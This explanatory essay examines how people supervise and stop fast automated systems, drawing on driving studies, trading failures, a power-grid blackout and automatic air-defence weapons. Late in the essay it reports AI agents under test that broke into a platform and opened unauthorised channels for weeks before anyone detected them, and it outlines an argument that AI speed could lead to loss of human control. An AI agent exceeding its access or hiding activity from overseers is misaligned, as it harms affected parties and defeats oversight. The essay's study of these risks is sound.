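Even a supervisor who is looking straight at a hazard may not respond. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments by Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid.

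Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 39%. These drivers crashed even though the researchers had told them about the system's limitations and their duty to supervise it, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. According to the paper, they expected the car to keep handling everything, as it had for half an hour, so they saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act.

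That result weakens the case for devices that check only where a supervisor is looking. A follow-up, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), used data from 54 of the drivers to develop an algorithm that predicts who will crash, and found three patterns of behaviour that preceded the conflict. A system could in principle use these patterns to slow down or hand back control early, but its designers would first have to test the algorithm on drivers whose data was not used to develop it.

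A clear request to take over worked much better. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) tested drivers in real cars with simulated automation. When they received a request to take over before the same kind of event, none crashed. However, for up to 15 seconds after the request, they looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers did, because they were also looking at the instruments and elsewhere. A driver may therefore have control of the car several seconds before understanding the traffic well.

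The first car's driver had to notice that the automation was failing, whereas the second car's driver received a command while there was still time to act. A plant can use the second arrangement only for problems that its automation can detect in advance. If a failure gives no warning, the supervisor has to notice it, as Volvo's drivers had to.

### AI advice in the control room

Control-room operators have more time than drivers but far more information to process. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 people handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI system that detected anomalies and recommended procedures and specific values, while the other did not.

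The AI group performed better and reported a lower workload, but it is less clear whether they understood the plant better. The paper reports greater situational awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next) in its abstract, but warns in its introduction that the system may reduce awareness and encourage over-reliance. Both could be true if the advice directs people to the right part of the plant but leaves them less familiar with the rest. Plants that intend to rely on operators to check the system should also test them with wrong advice and with the system switched off.

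An older experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, which Abbas and colleagues describe, also found that performance improved. Thirty-two graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant, and it cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%. Neither group of participants had an experienced operator's habits or years of reliance on a tool, and the greatest worry about supervision concerns those years.

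Abbas and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict from the logs whether a participant would handle a fault successfully, and it was right 95.8% of the time. They suggest that a future system could use such predictions to offer more help, or ask permission to carry out the recovery itself. A plant would need to know how well the model identifies failures. If 95% of operators succeeded, a program that always predicted success would be right 95% of the time but never identify anyone who needed help.

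### Bainbridge's irony

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why years of good automation can leave people unprepared. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle what it can't. But the routine work kept them skilled and familiar with the process. As automation becomes more reliable, people have to step in less often but for harder problems, and with less practice.

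If a plant needs a manual takeover once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew handles one every five years on average. If better automation makes takeovers ten times rarer, each crew will handle one every 50 years on average, which is longer than a career.

The plant may still be safer. If crews used to fail in 10% of takeovers, there would have been one failed takeover every ten years on average. Even if the loss of practice raised the failure rate to 50%, there would now be one every 20 years. But if the crews had kept their original skill, there would be one every 100 years, so the loss of skill would cancel nearly half the benefit of the better automation.

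Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI makes the irony worse, because people hand over their reasoning as well as their manual tasks. They cite studies that link extended use of AI to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. In one study, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. Much of this research concerns writing and programming, and Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own, so the paper doesn't show how quickly a reactor operator would lose skill.

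They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The point about the pace of change is weaker for industrial plants, where a control system may stay much the same for years and operators have time to learn its faults.

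They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's subjects did not face. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired operators approve whatever sounds confident, further training will favour confident proposals over correct ones, and the operators' task will become harder. A plant can avoid this by training its system on how the process turned out rather than on operators' approval.

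### Drills and manual running

The usual remedies are to have operators rehearse rare events in drills and regularly do the job without the automation. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times.

Some evidence suggests that rehearsal helps. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about 1 second faster the second time than the first, one of the largest effects in their analysis. But the second takeover came in the same drive or in a second session, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. In the chemical-plant drills described earlier, operators gave 98 correct responses out of 98, but the drills didn't show how much of that was due to practice. This evidence isn't enough to decide whether a plant should drill its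 crews monthly or yearly.

Telling people to stay alert seems to achieve less; Volvo's drivers had explicit instructions. Ghanem cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is hard to train away, but that people become vigilant again when the automation's reliability varies. This suggests that drills with unexpected faults would work better than an annual briefing.

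Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI system's output to see whether its supervisor catches them. Ten such tests can reveal a serious decline. A supervisor who normally catches 90% of errors would miss four or more out of ten only about 1% of the time, while one who now catches half would miss that many 83% of the time. In hazardous work, the errors should be planted in a simulator, or behind a block that stops them from reaching the equipment. Mitchell and colleagues add that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to judge performance. Operators who fear such misuse will learn to look for planted errors instead of real faults.

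Manual running carries risk because a person usually controls the process less precisely than the automation does. A plant can reduce that risk by scheduling it for quiet periods and keeping every trip active. People can't practise holding an unstable plasma in place by hand, so they need to rehearse the decisions they still make, such as which settings to use and when to end a run.

### The moral crumple zone

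A supervisor who fails to prevent an accident is easy to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human similarly "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities".

In the simulator study with the bend, none of the 32 drivers kept to their lane. At the 95% confidence level, this means that no more than about 9% of similar drivers could have done so in the same conditions, so it would be unfair for a court to blame a driver for leaving the lane there. The study recommends that lawyers reconsider what they expect of drivers in partly automated cars.

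Uber's crash in Tempe is less clear-cut. The operator was looking at her phone, and an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian in time. But the system alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to do anything useful. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* notes that investigators of this and similar crashes also pointed to over-reliance on automation and foreseeable misuse of it. The operator can be at fault for looking away while the company is also at fault for a design that relied on her never doing so.

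Ghanem worries about the opposite danger, that nobody will be responsible for what a machine does. He assigns responsibility to a named owner who sets the action limits and has the time, information and authority to set them well. This also answers Elish's objection, because the owner sets the limits without time pressure. He adds that having an operator who lacks the competence, information or time to review an action "is not oversight and should not be counted as such".

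That rule should apply to the safety calculation as well as to the question of blame. Suppose a design file assumes that a supervisor will stop nine failures out of ten, but the process allows only one second to respond. The supervisor will stop almost none of them, and the plant will have about ten times as many accidents as the file predicts.

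## Stopping a fast system in time

When both the action limits and the supervisor fail, somebody or something has to stop the machine. A simple formula estimates how much damage it does first:

harm before the stop = rate of harmful actions × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose a machine performs 50 actions a second and 1% of them are harmful, which is one harmful action every two seconds. If a person takes 60 seconds to notice, 20 to decide and 10 to halt it, the machine performs 45 harmful actions in those 90 seconds. An automatic limit that halts it at the fifth harmful action stops it after about 10 seconds. (These figures are invented.)

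The difference grows with speed. If the machine ran ten times faster, the person would still need 90 seconds, and the number of harmful actions would rise to 450. The automatic limit would still stop the machine at five, after about one second.

An automatic limit works only if it can detect harm. If it detects one harmful action in three, about 15 will happen before it has counted five. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions as harmful, it will stop a machine that is working properly about every 10 seconds. The designer then has to limit the rate of suspect actions instead of their total, and weigh false stops against missed hazards, as with any other threshold.

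The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily. In a power grid or a falling market, one harmful event can cause the next, so each second of delay does more harm than the one before.

### Five ways to stop or slow a machine

The table applies five controls to the same invented machine and counts the harmful actions in the first 90 seconds after a fault begins.

| Control | Harmful actions in 90 seconds | Main weakness |
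|---|---|---|
| Manual stop after 90 seconds | 45 | Somebody has to notice |
| Rate limit of 5 actions a second | 4 or 5 | The machine does a tenth of its work, even when healthy |
| Loss limit that halts at the fifth harmful action | 5 | It has to recognise the harm |
| Timed pause of 30 seconds after every fifth harmful action | 15 | The fault returns unless somebody fixes it during the pause |
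| Staged release, with the machine doing a twentieth of the work at first | About 2 | It finds only the faults that appear at that stage |

In practice a plant would set the rate limit just above the machine's normal peak, where it hardly affects normal work but catches only faults that make the machine speed up. A loss limit is better suited to a slow, steady stream of wrong actions, which would get past the rate limit. The controls also work together. A timed pause gives a person time to decide whether to use the manual stop, and a staged release reduces the harm from a fault that every other control misses.

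Like a trip on a single process, each limit should be separate from the software it stops.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best records of fast systems that nobody stopped in time come from trading, because exchanges log every order and regulators publish their findings. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

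Knight's automatic router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was preparing the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and did not retest the function.

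A technician then copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending new orders without registering that it had already filled the original ones. The router made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, about 19,000 for each order and 1,500 a second.

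Knight had a different problem at each stage of stopping the system. It had a chance to notice the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts, so the failure after that was mostly in deciding what to do and halting the system. That account mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to trace the cause. The monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

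In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused Power Peg to start running on those too. Going back to the previous version is a common way to stop a software fault, but it helps only if the previous version is safe.

An automatic loss limit would have avoided most of this. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion in shares it didn't own. If these positions had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million within a second. At that rate, an automatic limit a hundred times higher would have stopped the router in under a minute and a half, and normal trading would have been less likely to trip it. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some strategies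 in one of its trading groups.

Knight also staged the release, installing the code on a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the programme that used the code began only on 1 August, so the earlier stages did not test it on the orders that caused the trouble. Knight could have staged the release better by sending a few of the new orders through one server at a time and comparing the number of orders leaving with the number entering. The SEC listed the lack of such a comparison among Knight's failings.

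Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Five seconds in May 2010

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down by more than 4% fell another 5 or 6% within minutes, then recovered most of that second fall almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

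At 2:32 p.m., a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand and partly with programs that factored in price and time, had taken more than five hours.

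The rule contained a feedback loop, because the program's own sales could raise the volume it was following. Suppose each contract it sold led other traders to exchange k more. Volume would rise by 1 + k, and the program would sell another 0.09 × (1 + k) contracts in the next minute. If k were greater than about 10, each sale would lead to more than one further sale, and the program's selling would keep growing. Something similar happened when high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The extra volume allowed the selling program to sell faster.

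As the price fell, the value of waiting buy orders dropped to less than 1% of that morning's level. The futures lost 1.7% in 15 seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange operator CME before a Senate committee, described a final drop of 12.75 points, or just over 1%, in about half a second.

CME's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The pause gave buyers time to return, but it did not stop the selling program, which carried on until about 2:51, as prices were rising.

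CME Group (2010) said the pause led to the rally that restored the market that day. The timing and the regulators' account support this, though CME had an obvious interest in that conclusion and no one can know what would have happened without the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news were driving prices. A pause helps most when buyers are missing because they can't keep up with events. If they have stopped buying because the shares are worth less, trading will resume at a lower price.

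Other pauses that afternoon did harm. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and at about 2:45 many stopped together. Each firm had good reason to check its data and losses before continuing, but the stock market stayed open, and orders to sell kept arriving with almost nobody left to buy. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

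The CME pause stopped all trading in the contract at once, so no one could sell while the buyers were away. The firms' pauses mainly removed the participants that were keeping the market stable. *The Flash Crash*, a separate study of trading in the futures, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, so rules aimed only at the fastest firms would miss much of the problem.

### Kill functions and market-wide pauses

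After the crash, US exchanges began a trial in which trading in any of the largest companies' shares would pause for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Futures exchanges still use short pauses. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, overnight trading in S&P 500 futures stops for two minutes if the price moves by more than 3.5% within an hour, and the overnight price may not move by more than 7% at all.

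Other rules apply to individual firms. US Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear erroneous or duplicated. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders.

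The rule alone did not protect Knight, which had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied. The SEC announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). A kill function would have stopped Knight's orders in time only if something had triggered it early. Even then, it would have cancelled only unfilled orders, so Knight would still have owned what it had already bought.

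Central banks worry more about many firms acting at once. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and behave alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. Separate kill functions don't solve that problem, and a pause across the whole market is a better answer. If 20 firms used similar models and all switched them off in the same second, the result could resemble the second half of the flash crash.

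### When stopping is dangerous

A trading firm can usually stop sending orders without hurting anybody. An aircraft in flight, like the drones described earlier, can't just stop, so a pilot or a simpler controller needs to take over. If a patient's blood pressure depends on a continuous drug infusion, a pump that shuts down at the first sign of a fault may do more harm than one that keeps running at the last safe rate and sounds an alarm.

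The harm-before-stop formula can include the damage caused by stopping. If stopping the hypothetical machine did as much damage as 20 harmful actions, a stop would be worthwhile only if the machine would otherwise have run for more than another 40 seconds.

A power grid is an especially hard case because it has thousands of separate protective devices. Each can safely disconnect its own equipment, but the grid cannot work if too much equipment disconnects.

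### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators on its investigation, calls it the worst blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The last minute and a half went as follows.

| Time | Event |
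|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
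| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The cascade spread because the Spanish plants had been absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing it holds the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Each of the three main waves was larger than the last. The cascade would have died out if each megawatt lost had caused the loss of less than one more.

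Overvoltage can damage a generator, so it makes sense for a plant to disconnect when the voltage is too high. The owner loses a few hours of sales but protects expensive equipment. However, an owner who weighs only a false trip against damaged equipment ignores the harm to everyone else on the grid, so a threshold that suits the plant can be wrong for the grid as a whole.

Some of the settings broke the existing rules. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report, says that some plants had thresholds below the required limits and that some disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements. When the Granada transformer disconnected because of overvoltage on its lower-voltage side, the main 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts,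 according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. That was within the usual European limit of 420 kilovolts.

The margin was thin in any case, because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they generated less, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations also did less to control voltage than they should have. Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither see nor control, disconnected too. ENTSO-E found no single root cause.

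Grid operators in Spain had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, which could have helped, but staff had to switch them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had switched off some of the rest only minutes earlier, when swings in the grid had made the voltage too low. The loss of synchronism came 22 seconds after the first large disconnection, too soon for anyone to decide which reactors to reconnect and do it. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically.

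The automatic defences were fast enough, but they were designed for a different emergency. When a grid loses generation, its frequency usually falls, and the defence plan cuts off some customers to restore the balance. Power Magazine reports that these systems worked as designed in both countries. But cutting off customers does not fix overvoltage and can worsen it, because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. The official incident scale was also too slow for this event. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) quotes the final report's finding that Spain's voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, while the scale records a violation only after 30.

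Restarting took far longer than stopping, up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in some parts of Spain, and attempts to restart several regions independently failed. Designers of automatic stops for connected systems should therefore consider what happens if every similar device acts within the same few seconds. For generators, the panel's solutions include thresholds that match the needs of the grid and equipment that can stay connected through brief spikes.

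### Does speed take control away from people?

Modern AI did not cause any of these three events. Knight's router ran leftover code, the program that sold futures followed a fixed rule, and the Spanish plants disconnected at preset voltages. The events are still relevant to learned systems, which are also fast and automated, but they don't show how a learned system might misbehave.

Some researchers see in this kind of speed a threat to humanity as a whole. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the reasoning in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 page from a research group that studies the future of AI ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

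1. Advancing AI may bring very rapid changes in technology and society.
2. Faster change leaves people with less control, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
3. Events could become so fast that people have almost no part in them.
4. If people do not keep steering the future, it will probably turn out badly for them.

Speed could mean that AI systems act faster than the people they replace, that developers produce new AI faster than earlier technologies were produced, that AI speeds up other inventions such as weapons, or that society changes faster as a result. The trading and grid cases concern only the first.

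The blackout supports the second step well, since operators had the right equipment but not enough time to use it. Knight is weaker support because its staff saw the positions build up and had 45 minutes, but lacked a procedure and a working limit. With both, they could have kept control of an equally fast system.

The flash crash is a partial answer to the third step. Nobody could have reacted to a half-second fall, but the exchange's software paused trading, as engineers had planned in advance. The pause slowed events enough for other people and programs to adjust. AI Impacts lists a similar counterargument, that AI will probably speed up risk detection and response as well as the risks themselves. This argument has limits, since the fast defence in the blackout was against the wrong hazard and did not help.

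A case involving modern AI suggests that noticing the problem can be the slowest part of stopping a system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and about a week passed before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the agents had been opening unauthorised channels since May, and that OpenAI did not detect this until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

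Experts disagree about what such incidents mean for control. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that AI rapidly becoming too intelligent to control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass", and that companies have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do. The security expert Bruce Schneier replied that similar behaviour has since appeared in other tests, which makes it harder to dismiss as publicity. Both can be right, because an agent that people can generally control can still do damage for weeks before anyone checks on it.

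The fourth step goes well beyond this evidence. US share indices finished the day of the flash crash about 3% down, and Spain's transmission grid was running again by about 4 a.m. the day after the blackout. In both cases, people regained control within minutes or hours. AI Impacts also acknowledges that a claim about the destruction of humanity needs much stronger evidence than one about smaller catastrophes, and that the same argument would raise concern about many other technologies.

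The argument is harder to answer where nobody has the authority to call a pause. CME could halt every trader in its futures because they all traded on its system. Nobody has comparable authority over competing AI developers in different countries, or over two armed forces whose automated systems are reacting to each other.

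## Defence at machine speed: missiles and cyberattacks

Unlike the physical faults that make a power grid fail, an attack comes at a time and speed the attacker chooses. Engineers who are short of time can often slow a process down, but a ship's crew can't slow an incoming missile, so they have to detect it earlier or respond faster.

An opponent can also provoke false actions. The Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy* reports that the 2012 version of the US rules on autonomous weapons listed jamming, spoofing (false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure. Engineers can use past records to estimate how often a pump will fail, but records are less useful for predicting a defence's false actions, because an opponent who learns what triggers it can easily produce that trigger. If a battery has 16 interceptors and fires two at each target, eight decoys would use them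 all, leaving none for the real attack.

### How long a ship has

Some anti-ship missiles fly just above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. BrahMos Aerospace, the Indian-Russian maker of one such missile, gives its speed as 2.8 times the speed of sound and its final height as low as 10 metres. A standard formula gives the distance at which a radar can see it:

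d = 4.12 × (√h_r + √h_m)

Here d is in kilometres, and h_r and h_m are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For example, a radar 20 metres above the water could detect the missile from 31.5 kilometres away. The missile covers about 0.95 kilometres a second, so it would hit the ship 33 seconds later.

The crew has only part of that time to decide. If an interceptor flies at 1 kilometre a second and has to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, the ship must fire within 23 seconds of detection. If the radar takes 5 of those seconds to establish a track, the crew has 18 left to decide.

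To have time for a second interceptor after a miss, the ship must fire the first within 9 seconds, because it needs 2 seconds to see the result. That leaves the crew only 4 seconds to decide. If each interceptor independently has a 70% chance of hitting, the second attempt raises the chance of success from 70% to 91%. Firing both at once would keep the crew's 18 seconds, but it would use up interceptors faster and waste two on every decoy. Several missiles arriving together would cut the time further. One person deciding on eight of them in turn would have about 2 seconds for each, even with the full 18 seconds.

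A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 240 kilometres away, giving the ship over four minutes' warning. A ship's need for automatic fire therefore depends partly on whether it has radar aircraft overhead.

### What the crew sets in advance

The Patriot, a US ground-based air defence system, has two main firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks targets, and an operator authorises each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can also search for, track and fire at targets without a command for each one. Both systems compare a target's speed, height and direction with values that people set, so they follow fixed rules rather than behaviour learned from data.

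The person who switches on an automatic weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The crew therefore exercises its judgement when choosing the settings. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from a United Nations group of government experts, lists four things to limit: the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The table gives invented values for a ship's gun.

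| Setting | Example | Danger if it is too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Faster than 250 metres per second, below 100 metres and heading for the ship | A friendly jet meets the criteria |
| Area | Within 3 kilometres, away from other ships | Stray rounds hit a friendly ship |
| Duration | 10 minutes after an attack warning | Friendly traffic passes while the gun is active |
| Number of engagements | Two, then ask the crew | Decoys use up the ammunition |

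The length of time a system is left on automatic fire is an easy setting to overlook. Suppose 30 friendly aircraft an hour cross the defended area, and the system would wrongly fire at one in 100,000. Over 30 days of continuous automatic fire, it would have about a one in five chance of firing at one or more of them. If the crew switched it on for only 20 minutes a day, the chance over the same period would fall to about one in 330. But such short use protects the area only if the crew gets a warning before an attack.

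In February 1991, the Phalanx gun on the US frigate Jarrett fired at chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. The nearby battleship Missouri had released the chaff to defend against an Iraqi missile. Some of the rounds hit the Missouri, according to the US Defense Department's *Environmental Exposure Report* (2000), a study of depleted uranium in the Gulf War. The Phalanx could not detect that a friendly ship was behind its target, so the crew could have avoided the hit only by restricting where or when the gun could fire.

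### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission on 23 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the report of a British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry, found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad because they covered missiles from around the world instead of the specific threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had probably failed.

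The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, much longer than the ship's crew in the earlier example, but they had little information with which to question the computer's classification. The board found that they were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace.

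Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the 2012 rules, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how this safeguard failed on 2 April. A false track of a ballistic missile appeared, and an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The officer did not order it to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Standby had protected friendly aircraft only until someone readied the launchers for a possible attack.

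*Patriot System Performance* (2005), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 Iraq war a success. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the board counted eight confirmed kills and one probable. But it found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than it suited this war, in which allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or over 4,500 for each missile engaged.

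The two losses amount to about one in 20,000 sorties, which is a low rate but was still disastrous with so many friendly aircraft flying. The board called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also called for better identification of aircraft and a better shared picture of the airspace. More operator control would slow the response to a heavy attack, so the choice of mode should depend on how many missiles and how many friendly aircraft the crew expects.

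### Lives lost by waiting

The case for automatic fire starts with attacks in which a crew did not act in time. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. The US Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987) found that the ship did not fire in its own defence and that its Phalanx gun was on standby. The gun could not stop the missiles while on standby. Even if it had been active, it might not have saved the ship, because the ship's structure may have blocked the line of fire.

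Human approval doesn't reliably prevent misidentification either. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with its captain's authorisation, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members under pressure reported that it was descending.

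The best evidence for automatic defence is the short time available to intercept a missile, together with the missiles that Patriots stopped in 2003. We cannot tell from those interceptions how many more lives automatic mode saved than semi-automatic mode would have, because we cannot observe how the same attacks would have ended in semi-automatic mode.

### Misidentification and escalation

Scharre argues that autonomy changes the scale of a mistake. A tired operator may misjudge one aircraft, but a software error can recur in every battery that uses the software until somebody notices. The Tornado inquiry partly supports this argument, because the broad criteria for identifying missiles were a weakness of the system rather than of one crew. A learned classifier would probably make the problem worse, because nobody could read its criteria in advance and an opponent who found an image or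 signal that fooled it could use the same trick repeatedly.

His other argument is that two automatic systems reacting to each other could cause a "flash war", similar to the flash crash in share trading. Rival armed forces keep their software secret, so nobody can test how the two systems will behave together. Suppose each automatic action provokes an average of 1.2 actions from the other side, and each response takes 30 seconds. After five minutes, the rate of attack would be about six times the initial rate. If each action provoked fewer than one response on average, the exchange would die out.

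Whether an automatic system provokes a response depends more on its purpose than on its speed. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile usually damages nothing on the other side, so it gives the opponent's system little to react to. A system that automatically fires back at the launcher or shoots down a crewed aircraft does provoke a response. A country can therefore automate interception and leave retaliation to people, although an opponent may find it hard to tell which kind of system it faces.

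The evidence for escalation between automatic systems is limited. The flash crash shows that programs can amplify each other's actions, but it happened in a market rather than a war. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, reports a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The players were people imagining how future forces might behave, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't measure how likely it is. The evidence for misidentification is much stronger, because it includes real deaths and detailed inquiries.

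### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that those who authorise or operate the weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

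The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some systems, such as Phalanx, that defend bases, ships and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided an operator supervises them and their targets are objects rather than people. The exemption allows for situations in which people can't approve each shot, but a supervisor with 4 seconds to act can do little about a mistaken target.

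The policy is now under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for clearer definitions because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the human judgement requirement into law.

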